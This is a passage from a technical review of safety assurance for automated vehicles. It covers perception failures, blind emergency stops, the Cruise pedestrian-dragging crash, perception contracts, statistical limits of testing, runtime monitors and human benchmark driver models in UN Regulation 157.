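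NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March. In July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked for the figures needed to judge a monitor. It asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asked for counts of correct, false and missed alarms, and a list of conditions that the system cannot recognise.

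Other questions concern the driver, who must take over when the system fails. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. This makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver may take longer to notice the alert, and at motorway speed that delay may leave too little time to react. The letter also asks Tesla whether public statements such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" are accurate. A driver who believes that statement has less reason to watch the road in fog.

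Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. As of early December, there appears to be no published reply, recall or closing decision.

### Stopping without sight

Even a prompt alarm helps only if the vehicle can do something safe with the perception it has left. The switching rule for runtime assurance depends on whether the fallback controller would succeed from the next state, and if the cameras have failed, the fallback has to succeed without them.

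*Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (Laine, Chiu and Tomlin, 2020) calculates the set of states from which a vehicle can avoid another road user even if it loses sight of them now and never regains it. This set is called the Eyes-Closed Safety Kernel. The software computes the other road user's reachable set from the last sighting, then finds the states from which the vehicle has a path that avoids all of it. An ordinary avoidance plan can be less strict because it can rely on later observations, such as seeing that a person has stayed on the pavement.

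Suppose a person is standing 4 metres to the side of a car's path and can walk straight across at up to 2 m/s. If the car loses sight of them, they could be in its path two seconds later. By then the car must either have passed completely or be able to stop before the point where they would cross. The car is 4.5 metres long and brakes at 4 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay. We ignore steering and other road users.

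At 14 m/s (50 km/h), the car can pass in time if it is within 23.5 metres of that place, and can stop in time if it is at least 28.7 metres away. Between those distances it can do neither, so those states are outside the kernel. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), both limits are 15.5 metres, and the car always has a safe option. For this protection, a car travelling at 50 km/h therefore has to slow to 36 km/h while its cameras are still working perfectly.

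The guarantee applies only if the system detects that its perception has failed, and Laine and colleagues leave that detection to other methods. If the monitor takes an extra half second to detect the failure, the car at 10 m/s needs 20.5 metres to stop, and there is a five-metre stretch with no safe option at that speed too.

In that example, the car can still determine its own position. *Inertial Navigation and Position Uncertainty during a Blind Safe Stop* (Jonasson, Rogenfelt and Lanfelt, 2020) considers a power failure that cuts off all outside position data. Separately powered instruments still measure the car's acceleration and rotation, the speed of each wheel and the steering angle. The car uses these measurements to estimate how far and in which direction it has travelled, and tries to follow a path to a stop using that estimate.

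The errors accumulate while the car is stopping. In tests with data from an experimental vehicle, Jonasson and colleagues found that the position error grew significantly when the stop began at more than 70 km/h. One reason is that a faster car travels farther before it stops. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² and its estimated heading is wrong by one degree, it ends up about 0.8 metres to the side of its intended path when stopping from 70 km/h, and about 2 metres when stopping from 110 km/h. An error of 2 metres can put it in the next lane or off the road.

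A related patent application, *Vehicle Safe Stop* (Jonasson and Broström, 2018), turns this into a proactive rule. The software calculates the highest speed from which a blind stop would stay close enough to the intended path, and the car keeps below that speed in normal driving.

*Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2024) describes an emergency stop that needs no working electronics. While everything still works, the software regularly plans a stop from its current view of the traffic and presets a hydraulic and mechanical system to carry it out. If the electronics fail, the car executes the latest plan blindly. Like Pek's stored fail-safe path, this lets the car use its last good view after a failure, but it doesn't help with a road user the car had already failed to detect.

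### Is a stopped car safe?

Most fallbacks aim for a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped or reduced state such as standing on the hard shoulder. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines it as a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available.

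Reaching that condition also carries risks. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a manoeuvre that a vehicle carries out without analysing its surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends well. By this standard, a blind stop qualifies only if the software analysed the surroundings beforehand.

Stopping without perception is more acceptable at low speed. An unmanned protective vehicle that drives slowly along the hard shoulder has a "Safe Halt" mode, in which it stops without perceiving its surroundings. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) considers a failure to stop in this mode. A pedestrian in front of the vehicle could easily step aside, but people in a broken-down car would have very little chance to react. The vehicle could also drift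 into a lane full of lorries.

A safe stopping place can become unsafe later. *Automated vehicles* (2026), which examines how a vehicle should leave a minimal risk condition, notes that traffic may change around a car on the shoulder. A remote operator may then have to choose between leaving it in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, reviewed publicly documented incidents and similarly concluded that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash but does not guarantee that a car fits safely into streets that people manage. When cars block traffic, companies therefore face pressure to make them pull over quickly, which requires the cars to detect what is around them.

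### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

A Cruise robotaxi pulled over after a collision without detecting the pedestrian underneath it. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. He warns that the reports are partly redacted and recommends assuming that they show the company in the best possible light.

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a traffic light. After it turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

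| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She enters the crosswalk while the Cruise car accelerates |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 s | The Cruise software loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
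| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest |

The investigators calculated that the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had begun to respond as soon as she entered its lane. It braked late partly because the software had lost track of her. The software had tracked her for more than half a minute and recorded an image of the Nissan hitting her, but it did not treat losing her a few feet away as a warning. The car eventually braked for an unidentified object in its path.

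The first stop was a good fallback, but the next step was dangerous because it depended on correctly identifying what had just happened. The collision software relied on tracking from the moments before impact, when the car's body hid much of the woman from its lidar, and it wrongly identified a side impact. The car waited a twentieth of a second, then pulled over to reach its minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them.

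The check that eventually worked compared the wheels' rotation with the car's motion. The woman's body held the car back and a front wheel spun, so the car entered a degraded mode and stopped, although the software never detected the cause. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. But the check took four seconds from when the car moved off, and stopping took another three because the mode, though described as an immediate stop, slows the car gradually.

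The investigators found no hardware or software fault. A monitor that checked only for broken components would have raised no alert, even though the car's perception of its surroundings was badly wrong.

Koopman mainly recommends that a car not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including underneath it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests waiting for a remote operator's confirmation, which could have avoided the dragging entirely. Cruise had reason to keep its cars from standing in the road, since it had faced heavy criticism for vehicles that blocked streets and emergency crews. Koopman accepts that clearing the lane quickly is usually desirable, but thinks the situation after a collision is too uncertain for the car to do so by itself. Cruise's remote staff had a video and audio connection within five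 seconds of the impact, but the car was already dragging the pedestrian by then.

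## What can be proved about learned perception?

The investigators of the Cruise crash found no software fault. But software is normally at fault only when it departs from its specification, and nobody has managed to write a specification for recognising a pedestrian.

A proof needs a specification too. The specification for a pedestrian detector would begin "for every image that contains a pedestrian", and somebody would then have to define which images those are. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) points out that no exact description of a pedestrian's appearance exists, let alone one that covers every camera angle and all weather and light. Any grid of coloured pixels is an image, and a program that could identify without error the grids that contain pedestrians would already be the perfect detector that engineers are trying to build.

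Definitions in words don't help much. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) discusses the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", which, read literally, excludes someone in a wheelchair. It suggests specifying a "person" instead, but the system still receives only pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, but somebody would then have to define what a leg looks like.

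Images are a bigger obstacle to proof than neural networks are. Researchers have proved safety properties of a network for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the aircraft collision avoidance system described earlier. Its inputs are quantities such as the other aircraft's position, so engineers can state exactly which inputs should produce which advice.

For images, researchers can prove a weaker property, that small changes to one image leave the network's answer unchanged. In work that Girard-Satabin and colleagues review, this held for 97 per cent of handwritten digits when each pixel could change by a tenth of its range. It held for only half of small colour photographs, even with changes limited to 0.6 per cent. The property does not guarantee that the answer is correct, since a network that consistently mistakes a pedestrian for a litter bin also has it.

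Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose using a simulator to supply the missing definition. The simulator's settings s include the number and positions of pedestrians, and g(s) is the image it produces. Engineers can then try to prove that the network's output is correct for g(s) at every setting s. The researchers did this for a toy driving example. The proof covers every pedestrian the simulator can draw, but it applies to real pedestrians only as far as they resemble the simulated ones.

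### How much error can the controller stand?

A *perception contract* defines how wrong the state estimate may be before the controller does something unsafe, which avoids having to define what a pedestrian or a lane looks like. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) uses it to split the safety argument in two. Engineers can prove that the system stays safe as long as perception meets the contract, because that depends only on the controller and a model of how the vehicle moves. They can only test whether perception meets the contract, because that depends on real images.

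The robot that must stay at least a metre from a wall makes a simple example. Every half second, its filter permits a speed of 0.4(x̂ − 1) m/s, where x̂ is the estimated distance, and its controller never asks for more than 1.5 m/s. At the permitted speed, the robot covers 0.2(x̂ − 1) metres before the next estimate. If x is the true distance, the robot has x − 1 metres to spare, so the contract is

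x̂ ≤ 1 + 5(x − 1), or x ≥ 1.75.

When the robot is 1.75 metres or more from the wall, no estimate, however wrong, does harm, because the robot can cover only 0.75 metres before the next one. At 1.5 metres, the estimate may be as high as 3.5 metres. At 1.1 metres it may be no higher than 1.5 metres, and at 1 metre any overestimate breaks the contract. The sensor in the earlier example overstated every distance by 0.4 metres, so it met the contract until the robot was 1.1 metres from the wall and would have passed a test done only at 2 metres.

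Astorga and colleagues learned contracts for a simulated electric vehicle that follows its lane by camera. They divided its possible positions and headings into 40 regions and ran the lane-detection network on 24,144 simulated images. After they slightly relaxed the requirement for a car near the middle of the lane, every estimate in 30 of the regions led to a safe command. With speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s, their software found a contract for each of those regions that covered all the estimates. They checked the contracts on images from 800 new simulated drives. In the safe regions, the contracts correctly classified about 99.9 per cent of estimates as acceptable or unacceptable. In the other regions, where the network was already making dangerous mistakes, they classified 80 to 89 per cent correctly.

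A contract can expose an error that does no harm. In one image, the network detected two lanes on a three-lane road, so the car held its course when it should have steered right. Holding course was acceptable at low speed but would have broken the safety condition at a higher speed, and the contract rejected the estimate.

The provable part of the argument also had gaps. For some contracts, the solver could produce only false counterexamples. The researchers accepted those contracts but acknowledged that they had not technically proved them safe.

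### Landing by camera

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) uses a contract to work out the conditions in which a system may operate. A simulated aircraft descends to a runway from 2.3 kilometres away, using a neural network that finds reference points on the runway in camera images. The brightness and the angle of the sun vary. The algorithm learns a contract from sample images and computes everywhere the aircraft could go if perception made any error the contract permits. If any of those places are outside the approach corridor, the algorithm removes the worst lighting conditions, splits the starting positions into smaller groups, and tries again.

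After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a contract that provably keeps the aircraft in the corridor. As expected, it had excluded many very dim and very bright conditions. It had also excluded some conditions with nearly normal light in which glare from the sun washed out the runway, a combination an engineer might not have thought to test.

The proof assumes that every estimate keeps to the contract, but only 92.4 per cent of the 40,000 samples did. The researchers use a standard inequality to allow for sampling error. With a probability of at least 1 − c,

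true share ≥ measured share − √(ln(1/c)/(2n)),

where n is the number of samples. With c = 0.001, the allowance is 0.9 percentage points, so the true share would be at least 91.5 per cent. Strictly, the inequality requires samples that played no part in fitting the contract, whereas the published algorithm fits the contract to the same samples.

In 30 simulated landings under the permitted lighting, about 410 of 30,000 estimates broke the contract, or roughly 14 per landing. All 30 landings were safe, probably because one bad estimate rarely moves an aircraft far. Of ten landings in lighting the algorithm had excluded, eight left the corridor. The contract separated good lighting from bad well, but the theorem doesn't cover a landing if even one estimate breaks the contract.

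*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a contract in reverse while the car is driving. Given an estimate, a second network produces a set of true states that could have led to it, and the controller responds to the riskiest. For example, if the camera-based estimate of a gap is 30 metres but the true gap could be anywhere from 22 to 35 metres, the car drives as if the gap were 22 metres.

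They tested this in 54 simulated scenarios in which one car follows another along a lane. With uncorrected perception, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with rain or fog. The correction made 33 of them safe and added 2.8 per cent to the average journey time compared with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true state was not always in the set, so the theorem's condition did not hold. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time.

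The theorem also requires a ranking of states by risk, in which any command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. The gap to the car in front gives such a ranking, but none exists for the drone in the earlier example, which might have to steer either way round a pillar.

### Replacing the camera with a table

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated how likely the aircraft is to stray more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates rather than analysing them directly.

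The table divides the distance into five bands and the heading into three, and compares the network's answers with the correct ones for 11,108 images. The aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 of these, and the network classified 4,748 of them (67.5 per cent) correctly. It misclassified 2,139 as heading to one side and 148 as heading to the other.

A *model checker*, a program that works through every sequence of events a model allows, then combined the table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. In the published model, an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight has a 61 per cent chance of continuing straight, and otherwise makes an unnecessary turn. After one more decision, there is about a 1 per cent chance that it has exceeded the 35-degree limit.

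These probabilities are exact for the model, but the error rates in the table are estimates. The researchers assume that the images represent future operation and that conditions don't change. The model also treats errors at different steps as independent. On a real taxiway, glare that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next, so wrong turns may occur several times in a row. The researchers also computed confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images. The basic calculation took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, but the version with confidence intervals could not get past four steps in two hours.

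They also added a runtime check, which looks for patterns in the network's internal values that tend to accompany large errors. If it finds one, the system takes another picture. About 82 per cent of the images passed, and the network's accuracy on the heading was 76 per cent for those, compared with 70 per cent for all images. The check lowered the calculated risk of both kinds of failure. If each picture failed the check independently, three in a row would fail only 0.6 per cent of the time, but a dirty lens could make all three fail.

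A perception network's error rate can change greatly with the light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports TaxiNet's results separately for bright and dark images. When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, TaxiNet classified 964 bright images correctly and assigned 44 to one particular wrong state. It classified 499 dark images correctly and assigned 621 to that same wrong state. A safety probability computed from the bright images would therefore not be a reliable estimate for taxiing in the dark.

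*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a second probability to the guarantee. The method gives each error rate a range instead of a single value and calculates the lowest probability of safe operation that any rates within those ranges allow. It then uses data from a new environment to estimate how likely the error rates there are to fall within the ranges. The result might be that, with 95 per cent confidence, the system will be safe at least 99 per cent of the time. Engineers still have to collect data in the new environment and record the true states. The researchers tested the method only on an artificial route-following task and a simulated car climbing a hill.

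Another approach replaces the camera with a neural network that generates taxiway images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) joins such a generator to the control network. The combined network takes a few numbers as input instead of thousands of pixels, so existing tools can prove where the aircraft may go. As with the simulator, the guarantee covers only images the generator can produce.

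The computed reachable set can also be much larger than necessary. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the earlier method's reachable set for taxiing was 175 per cent larger than its own. For an emergency braking system with larger images, the earlier method could not prove any state safe.

Analysis sometimes shows that a system is not good enough. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox that draws conclusions from random samples, tested TaxiNet with noise added to every pixel. An aircraft that started 5 metres off the centre line and taxied for 100 metres had less than a 90 per cent chance of getting back to within a metre of the line.

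### How many failure-free hours are enough?

All these methods rest on test data at some point. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

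The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. By this rule, 30 safe landings in 30 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of almost one in ten.

The same rule applies to hours of driving. A common target for the most serious failures is one per billion hours, and showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without such a failure. The table shows how long a fleet of 4,500 cars, about the size of Waymo's, would need if every car drove day and night.

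| Hours without a failure | Failure rate shown at 95% confidence | Time for 4,500 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | At most one in 333,000 hours | 9 days |
| 100 million | At most one in 33 million hours | 2.5 years |
| 3 billion | At most one in a billion hours | 76 years |

One failure during testing raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The 30 billion miles that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated would take a billion hours at 30 mph, and driving that far without a failure would give only 63 per cent confidence.

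The result also applies only to the conditions and the version of the software in the test. Simulated hours are much cheaper, but they measure only how often the system fails in the simulator. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a camera failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, a combination that designers of simulated tests would be unlikely to think of.

Some perception errors matter more than others. In *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022) use reachability to find the obstacles that could collide with the car, so that engineers can set stricter requirements for detecting them. They cite a formula in which the rate of safety-critical errors is the rate of all errors multiplied by the fraction that are critical. If a detector makes ten errors an hour and one in a million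 is critical, there will be one critical error every 100,000 hours on average. But the rule of 3/n applies to the fraction too, so showing that it is no more than one in a million takes three million errors, none of them critical.

### Two sensors in the same fog

Engineers can reach very low failure rates on paper by combining sensors. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. Multiplying the rates suggests that both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million encounters. The correct formula is

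P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera has missed).

The last term equals the lidar's ordinary rate only if the two systems fail independently. In this invented example, they don't, because fog impairs both:

| | Share of encounters | Each system misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 99% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| Dense fog | 1% | 9% | 0.81% |
| All weather | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0081% |

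Each system still misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same pedestrian about once in 12,000 encounters, some 80 times as often as multiplying their miss rates would suggest. This happens even though the systems fail independently within each kind of weather. They may also share blind spots if engineers trained both on the same labelled examples, and a parked van can block the view of both.

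Testing each of two perception systems for a miss rate of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 encounters without a miss, while testing the pair directly for a joint miss rate of one in a million takes three million. Multiplying the two separate rates avoids nearly all of that testing, but it is valid only if the systems' misses are independent, which needs its own evidence.

### Ten chances to be wrong

Repetition causes a similar problem for a runtime monitor that has to judge actions from uncertain data. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe proposals, and a planner submits one proposal after another until the monitor accepts one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculate that if ten proposals are all unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

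1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

After 50 proposals, the chance is 92 per cent. This doesn't require a malicious planner, since many planners generate several candidates and try again after a rejection. If the errors are not independent, the chance for ten proposals can range from 5 per cent, when the monitor is wrong about either all ten or none, to 50 per cent, when it is never wrong about more than one.

Wan and colleagues address this by certifying the whole set of permitted actions together, so the chance that the set contains any unsafe action is at most 5 per cent. For example, the monitor of a robot approaching a wall could calculate a distance that is no greater than the true distance with 95 per cent probability. It would permit every speed from which the robot can stop within that distance. If the calculated distance is no greater than the true one, every permitted speed is safe, however many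 proposals the planner makes. The ten proposals therefore share a single 5 per cent risk instead of each adding its own.

They prove that no weaker condition is enough if the guarantee must hold for every possible planner, including one that knows the true state and looks for the monitor's mistakes. In the worst case, the probability of carrying out an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the permitted set contains an unsafe action. An action is "unsafe" here if it might leave the fallback controller unable to keep the system safe, so carrying it out doesn't necessarily cause an accident.

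For a whole journey, the result is

P(safety violation) ≤ Γ + η.

Γ is the probability that, at some point in the journey, the true state lies outside the monitor's set of possible states. η is the risk that remains after the design-time proof that the fallback controller works. The formula assumes that the monitor permits only actions that are safe in every state in its set, and that it computes these actions deterministically. It also assumes that the planner cannot bypass the monitor or loosen its checks, for example by reporting high confidence. Under these assumptions, the bound is the same for any planner.

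Γ is the hard part for learned perception because the set of possible states has to be reliable for the whole journey, not only at each step, and for all quantities at once. If a state has 13 quantities, each with its own 95 per cent interval and independent errors, all 13 intervals are right only 51 per cent of the time. Conformal prediction doesn't meet this standard by itself because its bounds apply to only one controller.

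### Two situations that look the same

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any monitor can achieve, however good its neural network. The limit applies when two situations require different decisions but produce similar sensor data. For example, when a car is about to pass a parked van, the road may be clear or a child may be about to step out. Passing at 30 km/h is safe only if the road is clear.

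The theorem measures similarity by *total-variation distance*, δ. This is the largest difference between the probability of any sensor result, or group of results, when the road is clear and its probability when the child is there. It is 0 if the data never help to distinguish the two situations and 1 if they always distinguish them. With δ = 0.2, the best possible guess between two equally likely situations is right 60 per cent of the time.

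Call the chance that the monitor permits an unsafe action when the child is there its risk, and the chance that it permits passing when the road is clear its usefulness. Uselessness is 1 minus usefulness. The theorem is

risk + uselessness + δ ≥ 1.

If δ is 0.2 and the risk must not exceed 0.01, the monitor may permit passing at most 1 per cent of the time when the child is there. No result can be more than 20 percentage points more likely when the road is clear than when the child is there, so the monitor can permit passing on a clear road at most 21 per cent of the time and must refuse at least 79 per cent of the time.

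If the van hides the child completely and nothing else reveals the child, δ is 0 and usefulness can't exceed 1 per cent. A larger network or more training data wouldn't raise that limit. The car can still take an action that is safe in both situations, such as passing slowly, or hand over to its fallback controller. Engineers may also be able to rule out the dangerous situation beforehand, for instance where a fence separates the pavement from the road. Moving to a better viewpoint changes the sensor data and can raise δ, but repeating a measurement that is the same in both situations can't.

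The theorem covers a single decision that the monitor makes by a rule chosen in advance, while the situation stays fixed. It requires an action that is safe in one situation and unsafe in the other, but the errors can follow any distribution. Nobody can calculate δ exactly for real camera images, because that would require the probability of every possible image with and without a child.

### What assessors accept instead

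Nobody can prove that a detector will find every pedestrian, so assessors generally ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can include a proof about the controller, along with test results, a hazard analysis and records of how engineers collected the training data.

*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a week of discussions among researchers and engineers from several industries. The participants agreed that safety is a property of the whole system, so a "safety metric" for a machine-learning component is a contradiction. Engineers can measure how well a detector performs, but they still have to argue from its performance to the safety of the car. The participants also found that safety cases have no standard structure,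 and they wanted ways to update safety cases with evidence from the road as fast as companies update the software.

The problem of defining a pedestrian comes back in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which sets out a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system that operates only in a simulator. The pedestrians come from the simulator's catalogue, which contains men and women in casual or business clothes, boys in jeans and sweatshirts, and male road workers. The list leaves out girls, such as the one in Santa Monica, and people in wheelchairs. An assessor can at least read the list and object to it, which is much harder to do with a neural network's internal values.

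At the start of 2026, four documents or groups of documents mattered most to assessors, and none of them set a maximum rate for missed pedestrians. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, as in the Cruise crash. Developers have to look for situations in which the design falls short, reduce the danger in those they find, and argue that the ones they haven't found pose an acceptable risk. *PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, gives an example of such a situation, in which a detector ignores a skateboarder for moving faster than the pedestrians in its training data. Troubitsyna and colleagues call ISO 21448 "notoriously ambiguous" for machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including whether the data include enough people of different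 sizes, ages and poses.

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 and in its third edition since 2023. Koopman led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case and an independent assessment. It lists topics the case must address but lets the developer choose the methods and the acceptable level of risk.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved more cautiously. Its 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, but not systems that operate without human supervision. It asks developers to define the conditions of use, show that the data cover those conditions, and check how well the trained model performs on new data. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI.

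A UN regulation on automated lane keeping has been in force since 2021. In early 2026, the UN's vehicle-safety bodies were preparing a broader regulation on automated driving systems, with a vote planned for June. The draft called for a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and physical tests. It also required manufacturers to monitor their vehicles on the road and report safety problems, since some failures will be too rare to appear in any test before approval.

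## Does acting early prevent more harm, and what does it cost?

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, contains two models of a human driver that differ mainly in when they start to brake. Approval authorities use them as a benchmark, so an automated car should avoid any crash that a model driver would have avoided. Researchers have run both models on the same recorded traffic, which allows a rare direct comparison of early and late braking. The comparison mostly concerns cut-ins, in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead.

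### Two model drivers

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) describe both models in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. The regulation's "competent and careful" driver is reactive. It ignores a car in the next lane until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if the two cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds. It makes an emergency stop, with deceleration reaching 7.6 m/s² in 0.6 seconds.

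The other model uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true. It first checks whether the other car, if it kept drifting sideways, would enter the lane before the automated car had passed it. If so, the model compares the gap with two distances. With the regulation's values, as listed in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), these are

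d_unsafe = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6) − w²/(2 × 7)

d_safe = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 4) − w²/(2 × 7) + 2,

where v is the automated car's speed and w is the other car's. The model subtracts a 2-metre margin from the measured gap. If the result is above d_safe, it doesn't brake. If the result is below d_unsafe, it brakes at 4 m/s², and in between it brakes in proportion. When a collision is close, a second measure raises the braking to as much as 6 m/s².

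Suppose the automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a car 58 metres ahead in the next lane is travelling at 20 m/s. The two distances are 42.3 and 70.3 metres. Subtracting the margin leaves a gap of 56 metres, about halfway between them, so the fuzzy model brakes at about 2 m/s². The reactive model would not brake until the gap fell to 10 metres.

The fuzzy model is proactive because it slows down while it is still unclear whether the other driver is changing lanes. It is also sensitive enough to brake for a sideways drift of about 11 centimetres a second when the cars are 4.5 metres long and 1.5 metres apart sideways. But it needs some visible movement before it brakes, so we can learn little from its results about slowing down for hazards that are out of sight.

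### Ninety-nine cut-ins in Germany

Mattas, Albano and colleagues proposed the fuzzy model in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) and tested it on drone recordings of German motorways. They selected the 99 most severe cut-ins, in all of which the human drivers had avoided a collision, and counted how many would have ended in a collision under each model. They also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes, where any braking was a false alarm.

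| Model | Collisions in 99 real cut-ins | False alarms in 243,897 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive driver | 9 | 3 |
| Simpler braking formula in the regulation's main text | 14 | 0 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins where the reactive model crashed, no human driver in the recordings braked harder than 3 m/s². Some drivers began slowing gently several seconds before the other car reached the lane marking. An emergency stop that began later did not prevent a crash.

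The fuzzy model also raised false alarms in 6.5 per cent of the harmless pairs. Most were mild, and the real drivers slowed at some point in 78 per cent of the same pairs, though often for other reasons, such as traffic ahead. The RSS model raised far fewer false alarms but braked much harder each time. In some purely simulated cut-ins, its early braking caused a collision, because the automated car would otherwise have been safely past before the other car drifted across.

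Anticipation made no difference in simulated cut-outs, where the car ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary obstacle, because there was no reason to brake until that car moved. A longer following distance would have helped, but the following car would have needed to keep it before the cut-out began.

Mattas and colleagues tested their own model on recordings that contain no crashes. They also assumed comfortable braking of 3 m/s², while the regulation uses 4 m/s². The regulation's version starts braking a little later, so it should raise somewhat fewer false alarms.

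### Thirty-eight near-crashes in America

Ordinary traffic is an easy test, so Olleja and colleagues used 38 cut-ins in which an American driver had narrowly avoided a crash. The drivers were volunteers in a study that fitted their cars with cameras and radar. For each event, the researchers removed the driver's braking from the recording and kept the car at a constant speed until the model being tested braked. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

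The reactive model crashed in three of those 24. It braked in 34 events, later than the human driver in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second. All three crashes involved a car moving sideways quickly. The model takes just as long to respond to a sudden swerve as to a slow drift, while people seem to respond faster in more urgent situations.

The fuzzy model had no crashes. It braked earlier than the human driver in 28 of the 38 events, and its median lead over all 38 was 0.7 seconds. In five events it was more than two seconds early, and in one it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

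Three crashes against none is a small difference. If the two models were equally likely to crash, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three crashes involved the reactive model. The absence of crashes among the human drivers is uninformative, because the researchers selected events that had not ended in a crash. The timing results are stronger evidence against the reactive model. It usually reacted later than the human drivers in the sample, even though the sample probably left out drivers who had slowed down early, because the study identified near-crashes mainly by harsh braking or swerving. However, the simulations had no traffic behind the car, so they could not show whether the fuzzy model's extra braking would have caused rear-end collisions.

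Olleja and colleagues consider neither model good enough for a regulation. If the benchmark model brakes too late, cars could pass even though they crash where people would not. If it brakes at the first small drift, it may already have slowed enough to avoid a sudden cut-in, which would set a standard that no careful human could meet.

### What reaction achieves by itself

Automatic emergency braking, which is on millions of cars, acts only when it detects an imminent collision, so it is almost purely reactive. The largest recent study of it is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. The study links equipment records for 98 million American vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. To allow for differences in how much people drive, it compares crashes that the system should prevent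 with crashes that it should not affect.

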